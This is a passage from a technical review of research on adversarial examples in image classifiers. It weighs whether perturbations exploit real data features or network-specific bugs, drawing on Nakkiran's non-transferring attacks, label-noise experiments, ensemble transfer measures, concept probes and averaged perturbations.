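Several other findings often cited as evidence for the feature account fit the rival account about equally well. Adversarially trained networks tend to have interpretable gradients, which would make sense if the same non-robust features caused both the vulnerability and the noisy gradients. But regularisation can also bring out clear patterns, such as those in Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers and the pen strokes that Galloway and colleagues reported. It may improve robustness for unrelated reasons.

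The transfer of perturbations between networks is also ambiguous evidence, since both networks may have fitted the same chance pattern in the same training images. Adversarial training could reduce accuracy because the network gives up useful features or simply because it is strongly constrained. This loss is small on MNIST, where the robust network of Mądry and colleagues scored only 0.4 percentage points below its baseline on clean digits.

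The relabelling experiment with shifted targets is very hard to explain unless the perturbations contain useful features. Leftover weights and accidents of one training set cannot enable a new network to classify clean images that neither network has seen. Leakage of robust features would lower the new network's accuracy. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, might still explain why an attack can alter these features with such small perturbations.

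The experiment shows that ordinary attacks use real features, but not that an attack must use them. As Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network, but a new network trained on them cannot learn to classify well.

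## Perturbations that carry no features of the target class

Ordinary PGD follows the gradient without restriction, so its perturbations can mix features of the target class with quirks of one network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, tried to build perturbations from the quirks alone. He reasoned that PGD may well make a photograph of a dog bluer to get it classified as a "plane", because planes usually appear against the sky. Other networks will have learned the same association, so an attack that must leave their predictions unchanged can't use blue and has to find something that affects only the network under attack.

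### Attacks that fool one network

Nakkiran trained a network f and ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, all of the same convolutional design (ResNet-18) and all on CIFAR-10, but from different random starting weights. For an image with true class y and target class t, the attack searches within the budget for an x′ that minimises

L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

The left-hand term pushes f towards predicting the target class, and the right-hand term pushes the other ten networks to keep predicting the true class. The search runs ten steps of PGD on the sum of the two gradients. It can change each pixel by up to 8/255, or the whole image by an L2 norm of up to 2.5.

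Nakkiran then trained new networks that were not used in the attack and measured how often they classified the perturbed images as the target class. He also repeated the relabelling experiment with shifted targets. The last two columns give the retrained networks' accuracy on clean test images.

| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network | Retrained, true labels | Retrained, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
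| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's L∞ perturbations labelled only 2.5% of images correctly, well below the 10% expected from guessing. They had learned to associate the visible objects with the wrong labels, and the perturbations provided no useful cue to counteract this.

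The right-hand term complicates this result because it rewards anything that makes the ten networks more confident in the true class, so the attack may add features of that class. In the shifted training set, those features come with the wrong label, which would lower the retrained network's accuracy even further. Random targets avoid the problem because they are unrelated to the true class. Crawford and colleagues ran that version in 2026 and got 11.3%, against 62.0% with ordinary PGD. With no competing cue to learn, even a faint feature of the target class should have raised accuracy well above 10%, so the 11.3% is better evidence than the 2.5%.

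Nakkiran's attack succeeded on nearly every image, so almost every CIFAR-10 image has a bug within this perturbation budget. But his attack was designed to find bugs. Ordinary PGD isn't designed to avoid shared features, and about half of its L∞ perturbations fooled a new network into predicting the same wrong class. Nakkiran concluded that PGD finds features, though bugs are also abundant.

These experiments used photographs, but the method doesn't depend on them. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the weights on constant pixels, which keep their random initial values, would be an obvious target for such an attack.

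### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also made a synthetic dataset that has no non-robust features, at least under any definition that depends only on the data. Each image is a plain square the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, which is 3,072 numbers. He made it as follows:

1. Choose black (−1) or white (+1) at random and set all 3,072 numbers to that value.
2. Add independent noise to each number, drawn evenly from between −0.1 and 0.1.
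3. Label the square by its colour, but give 10% of squares the wrong label.

A classifier could label the squares by adding up the pixel values and checking the sign of the total. Every pixel value in a white square is at least 0.9, so no change smaller than 0.9 per value can fool this classifier. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 squares until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Changing each pixel value by 0.01 then reversed the network's answer on almost every test square.

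The wrong labels cause this. About 500 black squares in the training set have the label "white", and only their noise distinguishes them from the other black squares. To fit the wrong labels, the network has to respond strongly to particular noise patterns.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues proved a general version in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020). Suppose that k small balls of radius ρ cover the data, each ball contains images of only one class, an image is equally likely to fall in any ball, and each training label is wrong with probability p. If the training set has at least (k/p) · ln(k/δ) images, then with probability at least 1 − δ every ball contains a mislabelled training image. Any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart. So if a classifier fits all the training labels, an attacker with a budget of 2ρ can fool it on any test image by moving that image onto a mislabelled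 training image in the same ball.

For the squares, k is 2, ρ is 0.1 and p is 0.1. The formula gives 20 × ln(200), so 106 training images are enough for 99% certainty. The proof holds for any kind of classifier, but it guarantees success only at a budget of 0.2, whereas Nakkiran needed 0.01.

A rough calculation suggests where the extra factor of 20 comes from. Suppose the network memorises the 500 mislabelled black squares by adding up their noise patterns into one set of weights. A memorised square then scores about 10 from its own pattern, give or take 4 from its chance overlap with the others. An ordinary black square scores about 0, give or take 4. An attacker who moves every number by 0.01 in the direction of its weight adds about 32 to the score, three times what a memorised square gets. As in the linear account, many tiny changes add up, but here the weights contain only memorised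 noise.

Several changes remove the vulnerability. Nakkiran found that stopping training after one pass through the data, when the network has learned the colour rule but not yet the exceptions, gives a robust classifier. Using correct labels also removes the vulnerability, because there are then no exceptions to learn. Removing the pixel noise has the same effect, because all black squares would then be identical and any network would have to classify them the same way.

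Nakkiran deliberately avoided Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature, which he considers vacuous because one can invent a function that meets it for any dataset. For the squares, one such function gives the right answer for every possible square but the wrong one as soon as any pixel value leaves the range the noise allows. It is useful because it is always right on real data, and non-robust because a small perturbation reverses its answer. Goh's mixtures exposed much the same gap in the definition.

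### Wrong labels among digits

Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled digits in MNIST itself, so the squares are not entirely artificial. In an experiment halfway between the squares and MNIST, they took one image of a 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 noisy copies, and gave some of them the wrong label. The network couldn't fit the wrong labels when there was very little pixel noise, and it stayed robust. With more noise it could fit them, and its error under attack rose sharply even where its error on clean test images was still close to zero.

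They also looked at the network's last hidden layer during training. After 20 steps, the network had learned the clean images but not the mislabelled ones, and few attacks succeeded. By step 160 it had fitted both, and most of the successfully perturbed images lay close to mislabelled training images of the opposite class.

On the full MNIST training set, random labels likewise raised the error under attack much faster than the ordinary test error. With 15% of labels randomised, a baseline network fitted every training image, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 had random labels. This is consistent with the idea that adversarial training avoids memorising wrong labels. But if the training set had its usual 60,000 images, about 8,000 of the random labels were wrong, and the adversarially trained network still learned most of them.

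Wrong labels probably explain only a small part of the vulnerability of ordinary digit classifiers. MNIST contains few of them, and two people's 3s usually differ by far more than an attack budget, so most test digits have no mislabelled neighbour that close. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) also reports that human labelling mistakes harm robustness less than uniformly random errors at the same rate. Sanyal and colleagues themselves concluded that cleaning the labels would not be enough to make a network robust.

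### The reply from Ilyas and colleagues

In their published reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted both of Nakkiran's results. They said they had never meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, and that earlier theory had already shown how overfitting could produce such examples. They argued that removing the bugs would not be enough, because a network that relies on real but fragile features would still be vulnerable. They also pointed out that the squares cause no trouble without label noise or overfitting.

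They disagreed with Nakkiran's view that PGD leaks features incidentally. If the leak were small, they argued, a network trained on shifted targets would learn mainly from the visible objects, but in their experiment it relied more on the perturbations. In Nakkiran's results, how much the features matter evidently depends on the attack. His PGD networks relied slightly more on the perturbations than on the visible objects under the L2 budget (33.2% against 27.3%), but much more on the visible objects under L∞ (40.4% against 23.7%).

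Engstrom and colleagues also took the failure to transfer as support for their own view. Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer to other networks, and networks don't learn the target class from them, which fits the trend linking transfer and learning in the earlier comparison of five network designs. Crawford and colleagues later used this link to estimate how many of PGD's perturbations are bugs.

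### Measuring the mix

Crawford and colleagues attack one network and run the clean and perturbed images through four others, trained the same way from different random starts. They average the four networks' probabilities and measure how much the perturbation changes the average. If the average hardly changes, they count the perturbation as a bug.

They use the Jensen–Shannon distance. For two sets of class probabilities p and q with midpoint m = (p + q)/2, its usual form is

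D(p, q) = √( ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ/mₖ) )

It is 0 when p and q are the same and 1 when they have no class in common. Because confident networks produce larger distances, Crawford and colleagues divide by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes:

ensemble distance = D( f̄(x), f̄(x′) ) / D̄(y, t)

Here f̄ is the four-network average, and D̄(y, t) is the mean of D over pairs of clean images, one from the true class and one from the target class. A result near 1 means the four networks represent the perturbed image as a different kind of object.

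Suppose the networks normally assign a clean 3 probabilities of 98% for "3" and 2% for "5", and the reverse for a clean 5. D̄ is then 0.93. The table shows what happens to a 3 that an attacker has perturbed towards "5".

| Average probability of "3" after the attack | D | Ensemble distance |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (all four barely affected) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 74% (one of the four completely fooled) | 0.32 | 0.34 |
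| 10% (nearly all fooled) | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Crawford and colleagues report the share of perturbations with a distance below each of three cut-offs, the highest of which is 0.10. In this example, the distance reaches 0.10 once the probability of "3" falls to about 94%, so a perturbation that fools even one of the four networks has a distance well above 0.10.

They ran targeted PGD with 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The next table gives the percentage of successful perturbations with an ensemble distance below 0.10. It covers baseline training, adversarial training (AT) and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM, described below). A dash marks a combination they did not report.

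| ε | CIFAR-10, baseline | CIFAR-10, AT | CIFAR-10, SAM | SVHN, baseline | SVHN, AT | SVHN, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | – | 27.8 | – | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | – | 16.2 | 34.7 | – | 0.2 |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 42.8 | 3.8 | 21.5 | 14.2 | 0.1 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 36.6 | 0.2 | 10.3 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5 | – | 1.2 | 7.0 | – |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5 | – | – | 1.3 | – |

On baseline networks, bugs make up most of the successful perturbations at the smallest budget and almost none at the largest. Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often require smaller changes to the image than features do, and that gradient attacks tend to use features once the budget is large enough.

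The percentages are of successful attacks only, so they can fall while the number of bugs rises. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 94.1% on clean images, 66.5% at ε = 1/255 and 3.7% at ε = 3/255. Bugs therefore caused errors on roughly 18% of all test images at the smaller budget and 36% at the larger one.

The results also depend on the cut-off. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255, 51.4% of the perturbations fell below 0.05 and 23.1% below 0.01. On SVHN at ε = 8/255, 10.3% fell below 0.10 and 0.6% below 0.05.

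The figures are for the perturbations that PGD finds. At ε = 8/255, only 0.2% of these were bugs on the baseline CIFAR-10 network, but Nakkiran's attack found a non-transferring perturbation for nearly every image on a similar network at the same ε. A defence that removed every fragile feature would still leave the network vulnerable to perturbations like Nakkiran's.

### Small rotations and flips

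Crawford and colleagues checked their measure with a test that needs no second network. They had trained their networks on randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured images, which encourages a network to use features that survive such changes. A perturbation that contains those features should survive the changes too.

One experiment applied the same random changes to two sets of perturbed CIFAR-10 images at ε = 16/255, one made with ordinary PGD and the other with Nakkiran's attack, which produces perturbations that don't transfer between models. After the changes, 95.1% of the PGD images were still classified as the target class. For Nakkiran's attack, 3.9% were still classified as the target class and 85.7% went back to the true class.

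The two attacks clearly produce different kinds of perturbation, but the difference may not be that one produces features and the other bugs. Ordinary PGD uses its whole budget to make the network confident, while Nakkiran's attack must also meet constraints involving ten other networks. The images from Nakkiran's attack may therefore sit closer to the decision boundary, where any small disturbance would undo the attack. The test also compared two extremes at a large budget. It didn't check whether the low-distance perturbations that PGD finds at ε = 1/255 are equally fragile, and the claim that bugs dominate weak attacks depends on those perturbations.

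### Adversarial training and flat minima

Adversarial training makes both kinds of perturbation harder to find. At ε = 8/255, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 61.6% of images correctly, compared with 0.7% for the baseline network. Bugs make up a larger share of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network (36.6%) because manipulating its features takes a much larger change. On SVHN, bugs were rare at every ε tested.

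Sharpness-aware minimisation works on the weights instead of the pixels:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over small e of L(θ + e, x, y) ]

This training rule favours weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. Crawford and colleagues tried it because, in the examples they plotted, the loss formed a narrow pit around a bug but was about as flat around other perturbed images as around clean ones.

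SAM cut the share of bugs at ε = 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.7% to 0.2% on SVHN, but it does not seem to have made the features more robust. One test used the ensemble's gradients to find the smallest change to shared features that would fool the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 length of this change was 0.38 for both the baseline and the SAM network, compared with 1.61 for the adversarially trained one.

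The accuracy figures are consistent with this. At ε = 1/255, SAM raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.5% to 79.1%. If the SAM network was about 94% accurate on clean images, like the network trained without SAM, then bugs fooled it on about 4% of test images, compared with 18% for the other network, while other perturbations fooled each network on 10% to 11%. Nearly all of the improvement would then come from fewer bugs.

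But SAM also makes separately trained networks more alike. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues found that two ResNet-18s agreed on 83.7% of the points compared after ordinary training and 87.2% after SAM. If networks share more quirks, more quirks will transfer, and the ensemble distance will count them as features. This could explain part of the fall in the share of bugs, though not the gain in accuracy.

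Ilyas and colleagues built a robust feature set from an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on a set built that way gave 2.0% accuracy at ε = 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network, and Crawford and colleagues also used the measure to explain this gap. Bugs did not seem to be the main cause, because only 9.6% of the successful perturbations were below the 0.10 cut-off. The new network had apparently relied on fragile features, which its training images still contained.

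### Whether transfer marks a feature

The ensemble distance measures transfer, which Crawford and colleagues take as a sign that the attack has changed a feature of the data. They justify this partly by Somepalli and colleagues' finding that networks of the same design learn similar decision boundaries. That study compared networks on planes that each passed through three training images. Attacks usually move images off such planes, so agreement there is weak evidence of agreement in the directions attacks take. Agreement was also lower for designs without convolutions, at 75.1% for vision transformers and 66.5% for MLP-Mixers.

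A perturbation can transfer without changing any feature. The four networks in the ensemble learn from the same images, so they may memorise the same chance patterns. The squares would be a good test of this, though nobody seems to have tried it. Two networks trained on the same 10,000 squares have to fit the same wrong labels, so an attack on one might well fool the other. The ensemble distance would then indicate features in a dataset that has none.

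Training the networks on different images would reduce the risk. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) came close to this by training 50 networks on MNIST, each on 10,000 randomly chosen training digits. Perturbations still transferred between them, so shared accidents can't fully explain transfer on simple backgrounds.

An attack can also change a feature without transferring to another model. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed this with MNIST 3s and 7s in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They altered two centre pixels in every image so that their values had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The product of the two values then predicts the class perfectly, and a quadratic model can use it but a linear one can't. Reversing the relation between the signs changed the best feature in the dataset but fooled only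 the quadratic model. This example is less relevant to Crawford and colleagues' ensembles, whose members all have the same design.

Networks with the same design can still use the same features differently. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) counted how often a perturbation made a second network predict a different wrong class from the first. On STL-10 photographs, this happened in around 20% of cases under a targeted one-step attack, even between networks with the same design and starting weights. They suggest that a perturbation of a cat image can contain some features of dogs and some of frogs, and that each network weights these differently. The ensemble distance still works fairly well in such cases, because it rises whenever the average output moves, regardless of which class gains probability.

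Waseda and colleagues think the same idea largely explains Nakkiran's perturbations, which might contain features that only the attacked network uses. The 11.3% result makes this unlikely, because a new network with nothing else to learn from should have learned those features if they predicted the class.

Another problem is that probabilities change little when networks are confident. Suppose the ensemble's log-odds for the true class (the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities) fall from 8 to 4. The perturbation has moved the ensemble halfway to the boundary, but the probability drops only from 99.97% to 98.2%, and the ensemble distance is 0.09. The perturbation would count as a bug even if it consisted entirely of features. Weak attacks are the most likely to stop halfway, so the 64.3% at ε = 1/255 is probably too high. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and features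 to lie on a continuous scale, and warn that the assumption may fail where training runs differ a lot in performance.

### Transfer on plain backgrounds

No published study seems to have applied the ensemble distance to images with simple backgrounds. SVHN doesn't qualify, because its images are photographs of digits with varied colours, lighting and neighbouring digits. Katzir and Elovici (2021) ran the closest experiment, in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* They trained 101 convolutional networks on MNIST that differed only in their starting weights. They then attacked one network with a method that follows its decision boundary, making 100 perturbations for each of 1,000 test digits. On average, a perturbation fooled 8% of the other 100 networks, and only 2% into the same wrong class. The figures for CIFAR-10, with a different network design, were 36% and 23%.

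These perturbations stop right at the attacked network's boundary, which lowers transfer even when networks share a feature. But that alone should not reduce transfer to 8%. If all the networks were about equally weak in the direction the attack found, the attacked network's boundary would be closer than another network's only about half the time, and the perturbation would fool about half of the other networks. The attack must therefore have found directions in which this one network was unusually weak. We can't tell from the experiment whether those directions involve no feature at all or a shared feature that this network weighs too heavily.

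Slightly larger perturbations transfer far better. Tramèr and colleagues found that MNIST digits had to move an average L2 distance of 1.64 along the gradient of a fully connected network to cross its decision boundary. In the same direction, a second network's boundary was typically only 0.32 away from the first. A perturbation about a fifth longer than the first network requires will therefore often fool both. At a length of 5, they found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the attacked network, of which 25 also fooled another. For convolutional networks the numbers were 15 and 2, so those networks shared fewer of the directions an attack can use. A length of 5 is large for MNIST, though, and some of those changes may have been plainly visible.

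The same paper includes a perturbation that is certainly made of a feature, because it was constructed without a network. Tramèr and colleagues moved 3s towards the average 7 and 7s towards the average 3, by a length of 4. People could still read the digits easily, although some showed a faint trace of the other digit. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. So a class feature does transfer across models on digits, but the convolutional network depended on this one much less than the other two models did.

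Katzir and Elovici also tested their MNIST perturbations on 100 random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees. The same kind of perturbation that fooled 8% of the convolutional networks fooled 74% of the forests. Forests probably don't share more features with a convolutional network than other convolutional networks do. Trees split on the exact values of single pixels, so faint grey on a black background can probably send a digit down the wrong branch whether or not the pattern carries features of the target class. A high transfer rate can therefore arise either because the classifiers share features or because the second one is fragile.

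## Searching perturbations for recognisable shapes and concepts

Transfer shows whether two networks respond to the same perturbation, but not what in it they respond to. If an attack adds features of a tomato to a picture of a lemon, researchers should be able to find them, perhaps as redness or a round outline. They have searched for such features in the attacked network with concept probes, which are linear classifiers trained on its internal activations to detect one named property. They have also averaged many perturbations until a shape appears. Nearly all of this work used photographs, but one of the averaging experiments included MNIST.

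### Lemons, tomatoes and bananas

In 2024, researchers trained concept probes on about 2,900 photographs of fruit and vegetables in 36 classes. Two annotators labelled the photographs for colour, shape and background. The classifier used the vision encoder of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Each concept had its own probe at each layer. The researchers attacked the classifier with repeated FGSM steps and read the probes during the attack.

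When the attack turned a lemon into a "tomato", the last layer's probe for "ovaloid", the shape of a lemon, gradually fell and its probe for "sphere" rose. The sphere probe did not change at layers 0 and 6. When the target was "banana", the probe for "yellow" did not change at layers 0, 6 and 11. As the feature account would predict, the attack seemed to remove features that a lemon has and a tomato lacks, add features of a tomato, and leave alone those that a lemon shares with a banana.

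However, the classifier gets its answer from the last layer, so any successful attack has to move that layer towards "tomato". Let h be the last layer's activations. A probe with weights p and bias b gives its concept the probability

σ(p·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose the classifier is linear in h, and u is the direction of length 1 that raises "tomato" fastest relative to "lemon". If the attack moves h a distance c along u, the probe's log-odds change by

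c · ‖p‖ · cos(angle between p and u)

Tomatoes are round and lemons are not, so a sphere probe trained on such pictures will probably point partly along u. If ‖p‖ = 1, the cosine between p and u is 0.4, and c = 10, the log-odds rise by 4, which could take the probability of "sphere" from 5% to 74%. This calculation doesn't depend on what the attack did to the pixels, so exploiting a quirk of this one network would raise the probe's output as much as adding a faint round outline.

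The same reasoning explains the banana result. Lemons and bananas are both yellow, so there is no reason for the yellow probe to point along the direction that separates them, and its output should stay the same whatever the perturbation contains.

The probe results are informative because an attack could in principle raise the "tomato" score using only directions at right angles to the sphere probe, and this one did not. But nothing in the attack steered it away from the sphere probe's direction.

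The lack of change in the early layers is also hard to interpret. It might mean that the perturbation contained nothing round, but the sphere probe was worse at detecting even real spheres in early layers than in late ones, so it may have missed a faint one. Colour would have been a better test, because the red and yellow probes worked about equally well at every layer. If the perturbation had added a tomato's colour, the score for "red" should have risen in the early layers. However, the group compared only the two shapes for this attack.

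The group was not confident that the probes measured the intended concepts, and thought the late appearance of "sphere" might be an artefact of its labels. Some concepts nearly coincided with classes; "pulp", for example, mostly meant "orange or lemon". More robust probes did not improve the group's checks. The group suggested that disagreement between early and late probes might reveal an attack, but called this an early-stage claim.

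### Controls for a correlated probe

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how accurate a probe can be without learning its concept. They tested probes for 148 kinds of object, such as dogs and buildings, on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs. For each object, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then collected 50 pictures in which the probe wrongly detected the object, and trained a second probe to tell these from other pictures without the object. None of the second probe's training pictures contained the object, yet it detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for guessing.

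The two probes also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62. Probes for two different but related objects, a sink and a toilet, had a cosine of only 0.44. Ordinary probes evidently rely heavily on whatever accompanies an object. A plain background would remove the scenery, but a fruit's colour, shape and class would still be linked.

Several controls could separate the two readings of the lemon experiment. The simplest is to move a clean lemon's activations along u, without any attack, until the classifier outputs "tomato", and then read the sphere probe. If "sphere" rises as much as it did under attack, the rise under attack is not evidence about the pixels. Another is to train the sphere probe on round and non-round examples of other fruit in matching colours, with no lemons or tomatoes.

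Nakkiran's perturbations, which fool one network and carry almost no features of the target class, would be a clearer test. If they also raised "sphere", the probe would be following the classifier's prediction. The group listed non-transferable attacks as something to try. One could also show the attacked lemon to a second network with its own probes, since fooling the first network did not require changing those probes' outputs.

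*Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) introduces attacks that target a property of a network's concepts, not just its output. A similar attack could push the lemon towards "tomato" while holding "sphere" constant. If this took no larger a perturbation budget than the ordinary attack, the rise in "sphere" under the ordinary attack would be a by-product. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) shows that concept readings can also be fragile because subtle changes to the example pictures that define a concept can change what a linear probe seems to find.

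Attacks also do not always change the measured strength of a named concept much. In *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025), an FGSM attack on CIFAR-10 photographs made the classifier label airplanes as birds, but the strength of the concept "Airplane" changed only slightly.

### Following an attack through the layers

Researchers can also look for concepts without naming them in advance. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, 2024) attacked five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and compared the activations of clean and attacked photographs at several depths. The cosine similarity between the two fell increasingly fast towards the output, to almost 0.2 in the last layers of two of the networks. A probe in an early layer therefore has a much smaller change to detect.

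They then split the activations of a deep layer into recurring patterns and marked the parts of the picture where each pattern was active. When an attack caused fire trucks to be classified as taxis, a windshield pattern was still present but was active in different areas. A strong attack also produced a new pattern that they could not interpret. This is mixed evidence for the feature account, though patterns found this way are not always interpretable in clean pictures either.

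Mikriukov and colleagues applied the same method to the change in activations caused by the attack. Adding one or two of the change's main components to a clean picture's activations usually raised the target class's score and lowered the true class's score, though more slowly than adding the whole change did. For a given target, many of these components were similar whether the attack started from a picture of a vehicle, an animal or a fruit.

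They concluded that attacks use directions specific to the target class. But the later layers recognise "taxi" from some pattern of activation, so any attack towards "taxi" has to produce that pattern. As with the sphere probe, these components may describe how the network uses its deep layers more than what the perturbation added to the image. The change was also not always simple, since explaining 90% of its variance in ResNet-18 under PGD took 58% of the available components.

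With sparse autoencoders, researchers can search for many more patterns. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features. In an appendix to *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to a CLIP network, using dictionaries of 49,152 features for activations with 768 dimensions. They made 10,000 pairs of clean and successfully attacked photographs. In a separate check, they replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network on it.

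| Input | Without autoencoder | Autoencoder at layer 2 | Autoencoder at layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Random noise added | 98% | 98% | 85% |

The figures are the network's accuracy. The autoencoder, which was trained on ordinary pictures, removed very little of the attacks' effect. It might have removed most of it if the attacks worked by pushing activations in directions that no natural picture uses. This slightly favours the explanation based on features, but with 64 dictionary entries for every dimension, the autoencoder can probably reproduce many unnatural activations too. Stevinson and colleagues counted the features that became active but did not name them, and they describe the work as preliminary.

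*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to detect attacks on a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. It ranks the autoencoder's features by how much more active they are on attacked pictures than on clean ones, keeps the top 256, and flags any picture that activates unusually many of them. Many of these features were the same for everyday photographs and medical images. In the first block of the vision encoder, many were also the same across attack methods.

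The first block was the most reliable place to detect an unfamiliar attack. When the features came from an older attack and the test used a newer one, they caught 91% of attacked photographs at the first block and 35% at a layer near the language model. So early layers do change under attack, even though the sphere probe in the fruit experiment stayed flat there. (The two experiments used different models and attacks.)

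The early changes may have little to do with the target. The paper suggests that they involve fine textures and edges, and features that respond to attacks on both street scenes and medical scans are unlikely to represent parts of one particular object. But the ranking favours such general features because it averages over many attacks. A feature that rises only when the target is a tomato will seldom reach the top 256.

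### Averaging until a shape appears

Averaging plays a larger part in the best-known evidence that perturbations contain recognisable objects. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, started from the idea that each network's perturbation contains an incomplete piece of an object under heavy noise. They took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and 270 trained networks. For each photograph and each network, they made 10 copies with slightly different random noise and computed an untargeted perturbation for each. They then averaged all 2,700:

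V(x) = (1/mn) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢ(x + noiseᵢⱼ)

where m = 270 networks and n = 10 copies. Before displaying the result they multiplied it by −1, because an untargeted attack tends to subtract the object from the picture.

The averaged perturbations looked like the original objects. For one attack, people chose the right class from the list of 20 for 80.7% of the averages, compared with 5% expected from guessing. Menn and colleagues could not afford to show people the perturbations from single networks, so they tested both single-network and averaged perturbations on a VGG-16 network that had not been used to make them. They ran similar tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Each pair in the table gives the share recognised from one network's perturbation, then the share recognised from the average. BIM is closely related to PGD, C&W searches for the smallest change that succeeds, and DeepFool repeatedly steps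 towards the nearest estimated boundary.

| Images | BIM | C&W | DeepFool | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5.5 / 56% | 4.5 / 38% | 5 / 38% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 / 63% | 10 / 46% | 10 / 21% | 10% |
| MNIST | 18 / 57% | 46 / 44% | 17 / 68% | 10% |

The averaged ImageNet perturbations were also strong. Menn and colleagues kept only the sign at each pixel, multiplied it by 0.02 and added the result to the photograph. For BIM, this lowered the average accuracy of four networks outside the 270 from 81.8% to 13.2%. Random signs of the same size had no effect. They then split the perturbations along hand-drawn outlines of the objects. Depending on the attack, the part inside the outline lowered accuracy to 32–37%, while the part outside lowered it only to 61–69%, despite covering slightly more of the picture.

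They took this to show that recognisable features account for most of the perturbation's effect. But the part inside the outline includes everything there, whether or not a person could recognise it. Networks probably respond more to the object than to its surroundings, so a meaningless pattern would also have more effect there. Shuffling the perturbation's pixels within the outline would have helped to separate the effect of recognisable features from that of location. An earlier version of the study, *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022), came a little closer to doing this. It set all the weaker values in the averaged perturbation to zero, and the remainder still fooled the test networks in the examples shown.

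### What averaging throws away

Averaging perturbations across networks keeps what they share and mostly cancels the rest. Suppose that 1% of each network's perturbation, measured by squared length, is a pattern shared by all 270 networks, and that the other 99% is different and independent in each. Averaging leaves the shared 1% unchanged and divides the squared length of the rest by 270, from 99% to 0.37%. The shared pattern then makes up 1/1.37, or 73%, of the average. The average can therefore show a clear picture of a shark even if each perturbation is almost entirely specific to its network.

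The same selection affects the attack results. A perturbation made from a single ResNet-50 reduced that network's accuracy to zero but left three other networks at 63%. The averaged perturbation lowered the accuracy of those three much further but left the ResNet-50 at 13%. Averaging makes perturbations transfer better by removing the parts specific to one network, so the averaged perturbation's success against new networks doesn't show how an ordinary attack fools the network it was made for.

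Which patterns survive also depends on what one averages over. Menn and colleagues averaged over 1,000 noisy copies of a picture on one network and found faint checkerboard patterns, which grew clearer with stronger noise. They suspected that these were related to known artefacts of network design. A pattern can therefore survive averaging because it comes from the network rather than the object. Averaging over 270 networks of diverse designs should largely cancel such artefacts, but not chance patterns that many networks learned from the same training photographs.

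Averaging can also remove real features. For targeted attacks, the averages showed recognisable additions only when the two classes were similar. Turning a hen into a "cock" enlarged and reddened its comb, and turning a Siamese cat into a "tiger" gave it orange fur and stronger stripes. There are many ways to make a car look more like a snake, and Menn and colleagues suggest that perturbations from different networks use different ones, which cancel out when averaged. An average with nothing recognisable in it therefore does not prove that the original perturbations contained only bugs.

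Recognition by another network is weaker evidence than recognition by people. In the earlier version, the averaged perturbations for CIFAR-10 cats had hardly any visible outline, yet the test networks still labelled them "cat". When the researchers gave four networks random noise, one labelled every sample "cat", and two others did so for 77% and 95% of samples.

### The averages on digits

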